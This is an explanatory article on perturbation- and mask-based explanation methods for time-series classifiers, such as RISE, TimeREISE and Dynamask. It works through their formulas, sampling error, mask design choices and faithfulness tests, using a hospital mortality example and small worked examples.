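# Mask-based and importance-map explanations of black-box time-series classifiers: how they work and how faithful they are

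## What these explanations are and what being faithful means

A time-series classifier is a trained model that takes in measurements recorded over time and returns a probability for each of several classes. Many of the best performers are neural networks with too many parameters for anyone to follow. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a prediction by hiding parts of the input, recording how the output changes, and reporting which signals at which times drove the prediction. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) describes this masking approach as currently dominant in the field. Its results can look sensible and still be wrong about the model, so a good part of the research is about how to check them.

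In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict whether a patient will die within the next 48 hours. Its inputs are three fixed facts about the patient (age, gender and ethnicity), eight vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, reproduced the task with 48 hourly values for each of these 31 inputs, or 1,488 numbers per patient. Suppose the network puts a patient's probability of death at 0.8, and the doctor wants to know which readings mattered. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method marks the most important tenth of the numbers, about 149 of them.

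### The input, the mask and the map

The input is a matrix X with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each signal. In the hospital case, T is 48 and D is 31. The entry x(t, i) is the value of signal i at time t, and f(X) is the list of class probabilities that the classifier f returns for the whole matrix.

Some entries repeat earlier values. The column for the patient's age contains the same number 48 times, and where a laboratory value was missing, Crabbé and van der Schaar copied the last available one forward. An explanation that marks the potassium value at hour 30 may therefore refer to a blood sample from hour 22.

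A mask M is an array of the same size as X, with values from 0 to 1. A 1 keeps the input value. A 0 swaps it for a replacement value r(t, i), which might be zero, an average, random noise or a value from a generative model; papers often call it the baseline. Values in between mix the two:

masked value = m × x + (1 − m) × r

Take three hourly heart rates and two possible replacement values, the patient's own average of 100 and zero:

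| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 80 | 90 | 130 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Masked, replacement value 100 | 80 | 100 | 115 |
| Masked, replacement value 0 | 80 | 0 | 65 |

The same mask produces a believable patient in one row and an impossible one in the other. Crabbé and van der Schaar standardised their signals first, so a zero in their data stands for an average value and distorts the input less. If the classifier's output barely changes when 100 replaces the value at hour 2, that value mattered little compared with a heart rate of 100, but it might have mattered a great deal compared with some other value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score inputs, argue that every such score depends on a reference value and that no method is free of assumptions. They want authors to report the reference along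 with the explanation.

An importance map is also an array the size of X, and it contains a score for how much each signal at each time influenced one prediction. Some methods build the map by averaging the classifier's outputs over many random masks, while others search for a single good mask and use its entries as the scores. To compare methods, Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. After rescaling, even a map in which nothing mattered much has an entry with a score of 1.

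### Why time series are harder than images

Many of these methods were first developed for images, where a viewer can at least see whether the highlighted pixels cover the object, such as a dog. It is harder to tell by eye whether the highlighted parts of a time series are the relevant ones.

The order of values in a time series matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a toy trading model that sells just after a price peak, buys just after a trough and otherwise waits. Identifying a peak takes three consecutive prices, so no single price triggers a sale. A method that treats the 1,488 entries of a patient's record as unrelated features ignores this kind of context.

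Neighbouring values also resemble each other. Blood pressure at 3 p.m. is a good predictor of blood pressure at 4 p.m., so hiding one of them removes little information. When Tonekaboni and colleagues tested maps by removing the top-ranked observations, they overwrote each one with the previous measurement because deleting a single value would not eliminate its effect.

Relevant patterns may lie far apart or in different signals. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that leaves characteristic shapes in two electrocardiogram leads, V1 and V6. A heatmap can highlight both places but cannot show that they belong together.

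Finally, people are poor judges of these explanations. Peter and colleagues contrast an electrocardiogram, which a cardiologist can read, with the waveform of a spoken digit, from which even an expert can learn almost nothing. When they trained a network to distinguish male from female speakers, its importance map over time was scattered across the peaks of the signal, while a map over frequencies was concentrated on the pitch ranges of male and female voices. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) observes that numerical scores become hard to read when dozens of signals and time steps contribute at once, so it turns the scores into short rules. In *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification*, Marti-Perez, Håvardstun and colleagues (2025) simplify the curve by replacing it with a few straight segments.

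Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people synthetic time series with highlighted stretches and asked them to predict a simulated AI's answers. Because the researchers had written the AI's decision rule, they could set the overlap between the highlighting and the decisive stretch at 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 percent than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, and even with perfect highlighting only some participants scored well above chance. Participants' own ratings matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct, which suggests that people given a flawed map have little way to tell that it is flawed.

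### What a user may want, and what a method needs

The doctor wants an explanation of one prediction, which researchers call a local explanation. Others may want a global explanation, which covers the whole model. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy the system might prefer a description of a class, such as the typical patient whom the network predicts will die. An engineer may want a surrogate classifier, a simpler model that imitates the original on every input. Local explanations of typical members of each class can be combined into a global one, as Marti-Perez and colleagues note, but the local explanations have to be correct first.

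If the map highlights lactate, then the lactate values affected the network's output. The map doesn't show whether lowering the patient's lactate would lower the risk of death, so it can't tell the doctor what to treat. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing effects on the output with effects on the patient as a major source of misreading in high-stakes settings.

Methods also differ in the access to the model they require. Some need only its outputs. They feed it masked inputs and record the probabilities it returns, which works with any model, even one available only through an online interface. Others need gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each input value changes slightly. Software can compute gradients for a neural network, but a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

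The labels in papers can mislead readers about what access a method needs. Crabbé and van der Schaar call their method perturbation-based, as opposed to gradient-based, and refer to the model as a black box. But they fit each mask using gradients from the classifier, so a hospital that could only query the network could not run the method as published. A method may also need data. FIT, proposed by Tonekaboni and colleagues, uses only the classifier's outputs, but it first trains a generator of realistic values on the kind of recordings the classifier learned from.

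### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model's output depends on, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two for language models, and the distinction applies directly to time-series classifiers. A doctor will find a map that highlights a collapsing blood pressure convincing. If the network actually relied on a quirk in how the hospital records its data, that map is unfaithful, and a faithful one would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, because people act on it.

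Asking experts whether a map looks right therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of judging faithfulness by whether users perform better with explanations. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

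They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that researchers can measure this only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

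### Sufficient and necessary

Most proxies for a mask's faithfulness either keep the selected inputs or remove them, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose a monitor records a patient's heart rate from chest electrodes and pulse from a finger clip. Both are alarmingly high, and the classifier predicts a high risk of death whenever either is high. The predicted probability of death is 0.8 with both signals, still 0.8 with either one hidden, and 0.2 with both hidden. A mask that selects only the heart rate therefore looks faithful when the heart rate is kept, but not when it is removed.

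The heart rate is sufficient, because it preserves the prediction by itself, but it is not necessary, because removing it changes nothing. The same is true of the pulse. Only the pair is necessary, because removing both signals changes the prediction. A method that hides one signal at a time would therefore wrongly rate both as unimportant. If the classifier instead required both signals to be high, each would be necessary, because hiding it would lower the predicted risk, but neither would be sufficient by itself.

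Masking methods optimize for one or the other of these properties. Under a preservation objective, a method keeps as little of the input as possible while the prediction stays the same. For the redundant pair, it returns either the heart rate or the pulse, and the choice may be random. Under a deletion objective, a method removes as little as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible, and it returns both. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe both versions and used deletion for the hospital data. The doctor's 149 marked numbers are therefore the ones whose replacement should shift the output most, but keeping only those 149 is not guaranteed to preserve the prediction.

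Such redundancy occurs in real data. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) examines a network that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every one. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient mask could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the rest. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) adds that a single prediction can have several minimal sufficient sets and that many explainers return just one.

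When signals are redundant, a surrogate's agreement with the classifier is also weaker evidence of faithfulness. A surrogate that uses only the pulse would match a classifier that uses only the heart rate on every patient whose two signals agree, but an explanation based on it would be wrong about which signal the classifier uses. Some papers call this agreement "fidelity" and others use the same word for faithfulness, so it helps to check which one a score measures.

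### Two difficulties that run through the subject

Nobody knows which inputs a trained model uses, so a map can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can insert a known pattern into artificial data and see whether a map highlights it, but Peter and colleagues found that every dataset with known answers in the software they reviewed was synthetic, and they doubt how well such data represents real recordings. Even with synthetic data, Baer and colleagues point out, a classifier can reach high accuracy without relying on the pattern its designers intended.

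The other difficulty is that hiding part of an input can make it unrealistic. A heart rate that drops to zero for an hour and then recovers is out of distribution, unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw a mild form of this in artificial signals with a rising trend, where methods that substituted random values often produced unlikely inputs and their maps were noisy. More natural replacements reduce the problem but can restore the hidden information, since a value inferred from its neighbours may be close to the one it replaces. Hiding everything important also doesn't necessarily bring the output to zero. In one of the brain scans, masking all the haemorrhages left the network's output at about 0.64, the value it returns for an average image.

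The hospital test shows how the two problems combine. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the top-ranked readings with each signal's average over time. Replacing their method's selections changed the predictions more than replacing any rival method's, but the predicted class rarely changed. Other readings may have carried the same information, the averages may have been too close to the originals to remove it, or the masks may have missed something important, and the change in output alone doesn't show which.

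## Building an importance map from random masks

Hiding one input at a time misses redundant inputs, such as heart rate and pulse when both carry the same warning. Random masking hides many inputs at once, in thousands of combinations, and records the classifier's score for each. An input that matters is kept more often when the score is high, so averaging over the combinations gives an importance map. The method uses only the classifier's outputs.

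### From images to time series

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the method for images in *RISE*, short for randomized input sampling for explanation (an unrelated time-series classifier has the same acronym). They multiply an image by a random mask, which blackens the hidden pixels, then run the network on the result and record the probability of the class they want to explain. After several thousand runs, they average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced, to get the importance map. In one photograph of sheep, the network also detected a cow. The maps showed that it recognised only the white sheep and had mistaken a black one for a cow.

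Petsiuk and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast the class probability falls, so a lower score is better. Insertion adds pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a higher score is better. On ResNet50, a standard image network, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered inputs, scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE used 8,000 masked images per explanation and LIME used 1,000, so part of RISE's lead may come from using more images. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method is computationally heavy and sometimes produces noisy maps.

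Wang and Cook (2021), in *Mimic*, applied the same formula to multivariate time series. Their masks have the size of the input matrix, and they compute one map per class, from which Mimic later extracts typical subsequences. A hidden value becomes zero, so they first rescale the data to keep real values away from zero:

rescaled value = (x − min + 1) / (max − min + 1)

The lowest value then becomes 1 / (max − min + 1) and the highest becomes 1. The method also needs a classifier that returns graded probabilities. Wang and Cook got only vague maps from a decision tree, which gave them no such probabilities.

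A year later, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022), in *TimeREISE*, redesigned the masks for time series and changed the way the formula averages them.

### The formula, step by step

Write s(M) for the score, meaning the probability of the explained class after mask M has hidden part of the input. For now, every mask entry is either 0 or 1. The importance of signal i at time t is the expected score, given that the mask keeps that entry:

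importance(t, i) = E[ s(M) given M(t, i) = 1 ]

An expectation is a sum over all possible masks m, each weighted by its probability:

importance(t, i) = Σ s(m) × P( M = m given M(t, i) = 1 )

By the definition of conditional probability, the last factor is the probability that M equals m and keeps the entry, divided by the probability that M keeps the entry. If m keeps the entry, the numerator is simply P(M = m). If m hides it, the numerator is zero. Multiplying P(M = m) by m(t, i), which is 1 or 0, covers both cases:

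importance(t, i) = Σ s(m) × m(t, i) × P(M = m) / P( M(t, i) = 1 )

The hospital record from the previous section has 1,488 entries and therefore about 10^448 possible masks. Nobody can run them all, so the method draws N masks at random and estimates the sum from these. If p is the chance that a mask keeps the entry, the estimate is

importance(t, i) ≈ Σ s(Mₖ) × Mₖ(t, i) / (N × p)

where the sum runs over the N sampled masks. This is the average of the masks, weighted by score and divided by the chance of being kept. RISE and Mimic both use it in this form. TimeREISE replaces N × p, the expected number of masks that keep the entry, with the actual number.

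Some later users of RISE omit the division by p. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a comparison method for neural networks that look for manufacturing defects, and its formula divides only by N. With p = 1/2, this halves every score and leaves the ranking unchanged if every entry has the same chance of being kept.

### A series with four points

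Take a series with only four points and let each mask keep each point with probability 1/2. There are 16 equally likely masks, so the exact importance is easy to compute. The classifier's score is either 0.9 or 0.1, and three different rules decide which:

| When the score is 0.9 | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask keeps point 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mask keeps both 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
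| Mask keeps 2 or 3 or both | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If only point 2 matters, every mask that keeps it scores 0.9. Half of the masks that keep point 1 also keep point 2, so point 1 gets the average of 0.9 and 0.1, which is 0.5. If the classifier needs both points 2 and 3, half of the masks that keep point 2 also keep point 3, so point 2 gets 0.5. Only a quarter of the masks that keep point 1 also keep both points 2 and 3, so point 1 gets 0.3. If either point 2 or point 3 is enough, three quarters of the masks that keep point 1 also keep at least one of them, so point 1 gets 0.7.

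Points 1 and 4 are irrelevant under all three rules, but their importance is never zero. It equals the average score over all masks, which depends entirely on the other points. An importance of 0.5 can therefore belong to an irrelevant point or to one of two indispensable points. Only differences between points in the same map indicate importance. This is a problem for any later step that treats zero as "unimportant", including one in Mimic.

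Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) describe the same limitation in *FreqRISE*, a version of the method that masks frequencies instead of time points. They deal with it by setting every score below a threshold to zero. On artificial signals, they kept only the top 0.3 percent of the map and still found every relevant frequency, but they have no firm rule for choosing the threshold on real data.

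*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which compares 26 explanation methods, points to a cleaner remedy. It calls RISE's score the "mean when included" and relates it to the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. For masks that keep half of the points, the Banzhaf value is the classifier's mean score when a point is included minus its mean score when the point is hidden. This needs no extra runs, because the sample already contains masks that hide the point. In the example, irrelevant points now get zero on average (0.9 − 0.9 or 0.1 − 0.1), and point 2 gets 0.8 when it alone matters.

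The subtraction doesn't show how points work together. Points 2 and 3 get 0.4 each whether the classifier requires both or either is enough. Rescaling the original map to run from 0 to 1, as TimeREISE does, has the same problem, because both rules then give 1 for points 2 and 3 and 0 for the rest. A doctor couldn't tell from such a map whether the prediction requires both the heart rate and the pulse or whether either is enough. The raw levels do differ between the two rules in this small example, but in a real recording they blend the effects of hundreds of inputs.

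The individual scores show whether the classifier requires both points or only one of them. Masks that keep point 2 and hide point 3 always score 0.1 if it requires both, and 0.9 if either is enough. Averaging the scores into one number per point loses this distinction. Preserving it for every pair of entries in the hospital record would require about 1.1 million averages, each based on fewer masks.

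Two other cases can mislead a reader. If the score is high only when a mask keeps exactly one of two points, both points get the same importance as an irrelevant point. A classifier might behave this way if it responds to a sudden difference between two signals. In the second case, a point that counts against the class gets a lower importance than the irrelevant points. Suppose the score is 0.5, plus 0.2 if the mask keeps point 2, minus 0.2 if it keeps point 4. Points 2 and 4 then get 0.6 and 0.4, and the irrelevant points get 0.5. After rescaling, point 4 has an importance of 0 and the irrelevant points have 0.5, although point 4 matters as much as point 2.

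### Sampling error

The values in the table are exact because they use all 16 masks. A real map uses only a sample of masks, so its values are noisy. If again only point 2 matters and we draw 1,000 masks, about 500 of them keep point 1. Their scores are 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The standard error of point 1's importance, roughly its typical distance from the true value, is 0.4 / √500, or about 0.018.

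This figure applies when the divisor is the actual number of masks that kept the point, as in TimeREISE. Mimic always divides by 500. The actual number typically differs from 500 by about 16, and a point kept by 516 masks would get about 3 percent too much importance. This variation raises the standard error to about 0.024. For point 2, the score is 0.9 in every mask that keeps it, so dividing by the actual number gives exactly 0.9, while the fixed divisor gives a standard error of 0.028. Counting the masks takes almost no computing time, so there is little reason to use the fixed divisor.

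An error of 0.018 is harmless when the relevant point's importance is 0.4 above the others, but single readings in a real recording usually have smaller effects. If keeping a reading raises the score by 0.02, its importance is only 0.01 above that of the irrelevant readings, which is less than the error. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many masks. Reducing it to 0.002 in this example would take 80,000 masks.

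Larger inputs also tend to produce more false highlights. If 1,487 of the hospital record's entries were irrelevant, on average about 34 of them would have estimates more than two standard errors above their true value by chance, and a map would show them as faint highlights. Brüsch and colleagues observed something similar in speech recordings. Their method still found the relevant parts with fewer masks, but it needed 10,000 masks to separate out the irrelevant ones.

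### Choosing the masks

There is no established rule for the number of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues chose 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another by trial. Brüsch and colleagues used 3,000 for artificial signals, a number that earlier theoretical work had predicted would give a low error, and 10,000 for speech. They say they know of no principled way to choose the number of masks, the share of the input to keep or the size of the hidden pieces. Wang and Cook report neither the number of masks nor the share kept, so readers cannot work out how noisy their maps were.

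The share kept is usually one half, mostly by convention, and it affects what a map reveals. The four-point example gives these values when masks keep a tenth, half or nine tenths of the points:

| Share kept | Both needed: points 2 and 3 | Both needed: others | Either enough: points 2 and 3 | Either enough: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
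| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Two redundant points almost disappear from the map when masks keep nine tenths of the input, because at least one of them is usually kept. They stand out strongly when masks keep only a tenth, while jointly necessary points barely show. Comparing maps made with different shares of the input kept could therefore help to distinguish these two rules, which look identical in a single rescaled map. However, when masks keep only a tenth of the input, about 100 of every 1,000 masks contribute to a given point's score, and the masked inputs are less like the classifier's training data.

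Most versions hide patches or segments instead of single values. Petsiuk and colleagues do this because changing single pixels independently can shift a network's output erratically, and because the number of possible masks is enormous. They draw a random 7 × 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it to the image's size with smooth transitions, and shift it by a random amount. The transitions contain values between 0 and 1, so the derivation above holds only approximately for these masks.

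A hidden value in a time series is often easy to infer from its neighbours, which is another reason to hide whole segments. Netherlands eScience Center's *Masking time-series for eXplainable AI* describes how the DIANNA software library builds segment masks. The user estimates how many separate events the series contains. The program draws that many random numbers and interpolates between them to the full length of the series. It then hides all time steps whose interpolated value falls below a cut-off, which depends on the share to hide. The resulting masks are binary, and their segments vary in length.

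This procedure could leave a time step unhidden in every mask. For example, with three time steps, two random numbers and one step to hide, the middle value is always the average of the two outer ones. It is never the lowest, so the masks never hide the middle step and the map cannot measure its effect. DIANNA's developers fixed this by shifting the grid by a random offset, so that every time step has the same chance of being hidden. They warn that explanations tend to be completely invalid otherwise.

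In the four-point example, an irrelevant point that the masks keep two thirds of the time gets 0.67 instead of 0.5 because the formula's fixed divisor assumes they keep it half the time. Dividing by the actual number of masks that keep the point restores the 0.5, but no divisor can help with a point that the masks always keep.

Segment length also limits the map's detail. If the hospital record is masked in six-hour segments, the map cannot show which of the six readings in a segment mattered, though randomly shifting the segments makes the boundaries between them less abrupt. Shorter segments give finer detail, but more of the hidden values can then be recovered from neighbouring readings.

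The last choice is whether all signals share one mask. A shared mask hides every signal during the same hours, so the map for the hospital record has only 48 different values and can show when something mattered but not which signal. Separate masks for each signal give all 1,488 values and can show both. But they also let the classifier use a redundant signal when another is hidden. A shared mask would hide the heart rate and the pulse together, and the predicted risk would drop sharply, but the map couldn't show how much each signal contributed to the drop.

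### TimeREISE: mixed densities and separate signals

TimeREISE hides different times in different signals. The user supplies a list of densities (shares to keep) and a list of granularities (which set the segment length). For every combination, the program draws N masks on a shortened time axis, stretches them by interpolation and crops them to the length of the series. With three densities, three granularities and 1,000 masks per combination, it would run the classifier 9,000 times per explanation. It can reuse the masks for every series of the same size.

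The program then adds up the weighted masks, divides each entry by the number of masks that kept it and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. Mercier and colleagues argue that mixing densities removes the need to assume how many time points are relevant. But the mixture is uneven, because a mask that keeps nine tenths of the input is nine times as likely to contribute to a given entry's average as one that keeps a tenth. Dense masks therefore dominate the average, and they reveal the least about redundant inputs. Pooling also discards the comparison between densities, which could distinguish redundant inputs from jointly necessary ones.

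Mercier and colleagues tested the method on 100 test series from each of 17 datasets, using InceptionTime, a neural network for time series, as the classifier. They compared it with five other methods: guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, feature ablation, occlusion and LIME. Guided backpropagation keeps only the network's non-negative gradients, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. Feature ablation and occlusion hide features or windows in turn. The deletion and insertion scores in these tests measure the classifier's accuracy instead of its probability, and insertion starts from a series of average values.

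| Average over 17 datasets | TimeREISE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.252 | 0.322 (guided backpropagation) |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.665 (occlusion) |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 4.686 | 4.684 (LIME) |
| Sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.064 (occlusion) |
| Continuity (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.057 (occlusion) |

TimeREISE had the best deletion score on 13 datasets and the best insertion score on 14. The insertion count comes from the article's table, which contradicts the figure of two in its text. Infidelity, which compares the map with the effect of large changes to the input, showed no meaningful difference between methods. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, and continuity adds up the jumps between neighbouring scores. Mercier and colleagues attribute TimeREISE's good continuity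 score to its smooth masks, so the score reflects the method's design and is not evidence of faithfulness.

The comparison did not include plain RISE, so the results can't show whether mixed densities and separate signals improved on the original method, or whether random masking with enough runs would have done as well.

One dataset also raises doubts about the two main tests, deletion and insertion. FaceDetection has two classes and 144 signals, and the network classified 68 of the 100 test series correctly. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, yet TimeREISE scored 0.008 for deletion and 0.997 for insertion. This is probably because TimeREISE ranks inputs from those that support the class to those that count against it. Deletion removes the supporting inputs first and leaves the opposing ones, which pushes the network towards the wrong class and its accuracy below chance.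 Insertion adds the supporting inputs first, so accuracy can be higher than on the complete series. Without FaceDetection, TimeREISE would still have the best deletion score, at 0.267 against 0.318 for feature ablation.

Frehr and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran FreqRISE with 10,000 masks on brain recordings of sleeping people. The average probability of the correct sleep stage rose to 0.95 during insertion, although the classifier was right only 80 percent of the time. During deletion it fell below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Frehr and colleagues note that insertion closely resembles what the method computes, since both use the classifier's scores on partly hidden inputs. The maps' entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread importance, was 99 percent of the maximum, compared with 55 percent for masks that the researchers fitted by gradient descent. Much of this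 evenness probably arises because irrelevant inputs receive a high background level of importance.

Plain random masking over time did less well when Brüsch and colleagues used it on networks that identify spoken digits and the speaker's gender. Its deletion score for digits was 0.207, against 0.121 for integrated gradients and 0.144 for layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network's layers. It also came last for gender. When they masked frequencies instead, random masking came first on both tasks, though narrowly. They suspect that it works best where a few inputs carry most of the information. This fits the sampling argument, because when importance is spread over thousands of audio samples, the importance of each one is barely above the noise.

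### Running cost

The time needed to produce an explanation is almost entirely the number of masks multiplied by the time the classifier takes for one input. Gradient methods are much faster, since guided backpropagation needs only a single backward pass through the network. Methods that hide one feature or window at a time become slow for large inputs. A FaceDetection series has 8,928 values, so hiding them one at a time takes 8,928 runs. Mercier and colleagues timed 100 maps per dataset and found that TimeREISE's runtime stayed nearly constant, while the runtimes of occlusion and feature ablation rose steeply with the number of signals and time steps. TimeREISE was slightly slower than these two for short series with one signal.

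The amount of computation stays constant only if every dataset gets the same number of masks. A longer series has more segments to tell apart, each usually with a smaller effect, so the same number of masks ranks the segments less reliably. In Mercier and colleagues' results, TimeREISE did not have the best deletion or insertion score on any of the three datasets with more than 1,000 time steps. They suggest finding the smallest number of masks beyond which the map no longer changes noticeably, but they don't report how many they used.

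## Fitting a mask to a single prediction

Random masking averages over thousands of masks, most of which keep some relevant inputs and hide others. One can instead search for a single mask with a specific purpose, such as identifying which tenth of a patient's readings is enough to preserve the prediction. The search can use the classifier's gradients to adjust each mask entry. Frehr and colleagues regard fitted masks as the more successful approach for time series.

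### Fitted masks for images

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, described a deletion and a preservation version of the search. If s(M) is the class score after masking, they minimise

deletion: λ × Σ(1 − m) + s(M)

preservation: λ × Σm − s(M)

The sums measure how much of the image the mask hides or keeps, and λ sets how heavily this counts against the class score. Fong and Vedaldi's program starts with a circular mask in the middle of the image and improves it in 300 small steps, following the gradient. Because the method needs this gradient, it doesn't work with a classifier that returns only probabilities, although they call it model-agnostic.

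A gradient search uses any change that lowers the score, even an unnatural one. In one photograph, the mask should have erased a pole but instead drew sharp shapes in the sky, and the network no longer recognised the image. Fong and Vedaldi reduced such artefacts by fitting a coarse mask and enlarging it, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search. Blurring the hidden pixels also caused fewer artefacts than replacing them with noise or a constant colour. In a time series, a mask that switches on and off every hour could also create an oscillation that was not in the patient's data.

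The mask also depends on λ, and there is no clear way to decide which value gives the best one. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) therefore fixed the share of the image to keep and looked for the best mask of that size. They repeated this for shares from 5 to 80 percent and picked the smallest mask that reached the score of the complete image. They call this an extremal mask. In principle, no smaller mask reaches that score, but a gradient search can miss one that does.

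In one example, keeping about 15 percent of the image gave a higher score than keeping all of it. A mask that maximises the class score can therefore overstate how confident the network was.

### Dynamask's objective

Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted extremal masks to time series and named their method Dynamask. For a chosen share a of the inputs, it minimises

prediction error + λₐ × area term + λc × jump penalty

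For a classifier, the prediction error is the cross-entropy between the original class probabilities p and the probabilities q after masking:

prediction error = −Σ p × ln q

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the hospital network originally predicts death with a probability of 0.8. If masking leaves this unchanged, the error is 0.50, its lowest possible value. It rises to 0.69 if the predicted risk falls to 0.5, and to 1.33 if the risk falls to 0.2. A rise to 0.95 also counts as an error, at 0.64, so Dynamask has no incentive to exaggerate the prediction.

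The area term controls how many inputs the mask keeps. The program sorts all mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list that contains the desired share of ones, preceded by zeros. Take a mask with the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and suppose it should keep half of the inputs:

| Sorted mask | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

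The area term is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.22 here. It pulls the mask's two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0. Sorting discards the positions, so the area term determines how many inputs the mask keeps, and the prediction error determines which ones.

The jump penalty adds up the absolute differences between consecutive mask values of each signal. Keeping a block of six hours in the middle of a record gives a penalty of 2, because the mask rises once and falls once, while keeping six isolated hours gives a penalty of 12. The penalty makes the map easier to read, but it also favours long stretches whether or not the classifier uses them. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it as optional and switched it off for the hospital data.

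Every mask value starts at 0.5, and the optimization typically takes 1,000 gradient steps. The weight of the area term is small at first, so the early steps mostly raise the mask values of inputs that reduce the prediction error. The weight then grows, up to a thousandfold, which forces the mask values towards 0 or 1.

### Three replacement rules

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace a hidden value using other values of the same signal. They offer three rules, which give different results for the heart rates of 80, 90 and 130 from the introduction:

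| Rule | Replacement for the 90 at hour 2 |
|---|---|
| Centred moving average, one hour on each side | 100 |
| Past-only average, one earlier hour | 85 |
| Gaussian blur with a width of one hour | 98 |

The past-only average suits monitoring and forecasting, where later values are not yet available. The blur is a weighted average in which a value d hours away has weight exp(−d² / 2σ²). The width σ is a maximum width multiplied by 1 − m, so a half-hidden value gets a narrower blur than a fully hidden one. The two averages instead use the mixing formula from the introduction.

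All three rules include the hidden value in its own replacement. In a long series, a blur with a maximum width of one time step leaves about 40 percent of the weight on the original value. Crabbé and van der Schaar used this setting in their tests on artificial data, so those masks only partly removed the values they were meant to hide. For the hospital data, they used a centred average over 48 hours on each side, which covers the whole record and removes far more of each hour's own reading.

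They also compared the rules by fitting masks to the same 100 artificial series. The centred average and the blur agreed on 85 percent of the inputs, and the past-only average agreed with each of them on 80 percent. Only a third of the inputs were relevant, so even two masks that each selected a random third would agree on 56 percent. If two masks of that size agree on 80 percent, three in ten of the inputs that one selects are missing from the other. The choice of rule therefore visibly affects the explanation.

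*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) adds that fixed local replacements are poorly suited to the long-range dependencies common in clinical data. Later methods learn the replacement values together with the mask.

### Searching for the smallest area

The user can choose the area, as in the hospital example, where the mask marks a tenth of the readings. Alternatively, the program can fit a mask for each of several areas and return the smallest mask whose prediction error is below a threshold. The user then doesn't have to guess how many inputs matter, but does have to choose the threshold.

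That choice is easy to get wrong. In one of their tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar set the threshold at 0.9 times the error of a mask that keeps everything. Such a mask leaves the prediction unchanged, which is when cross-entropy is lowest, so no mask can have an error below the threshold. For the patient with a risk of 0.8, the threshold would be 0.45, while the lowest possible error is 0.50. The printed formula is probably a mistake, and a reader can't tell from it which masks the program accepted.

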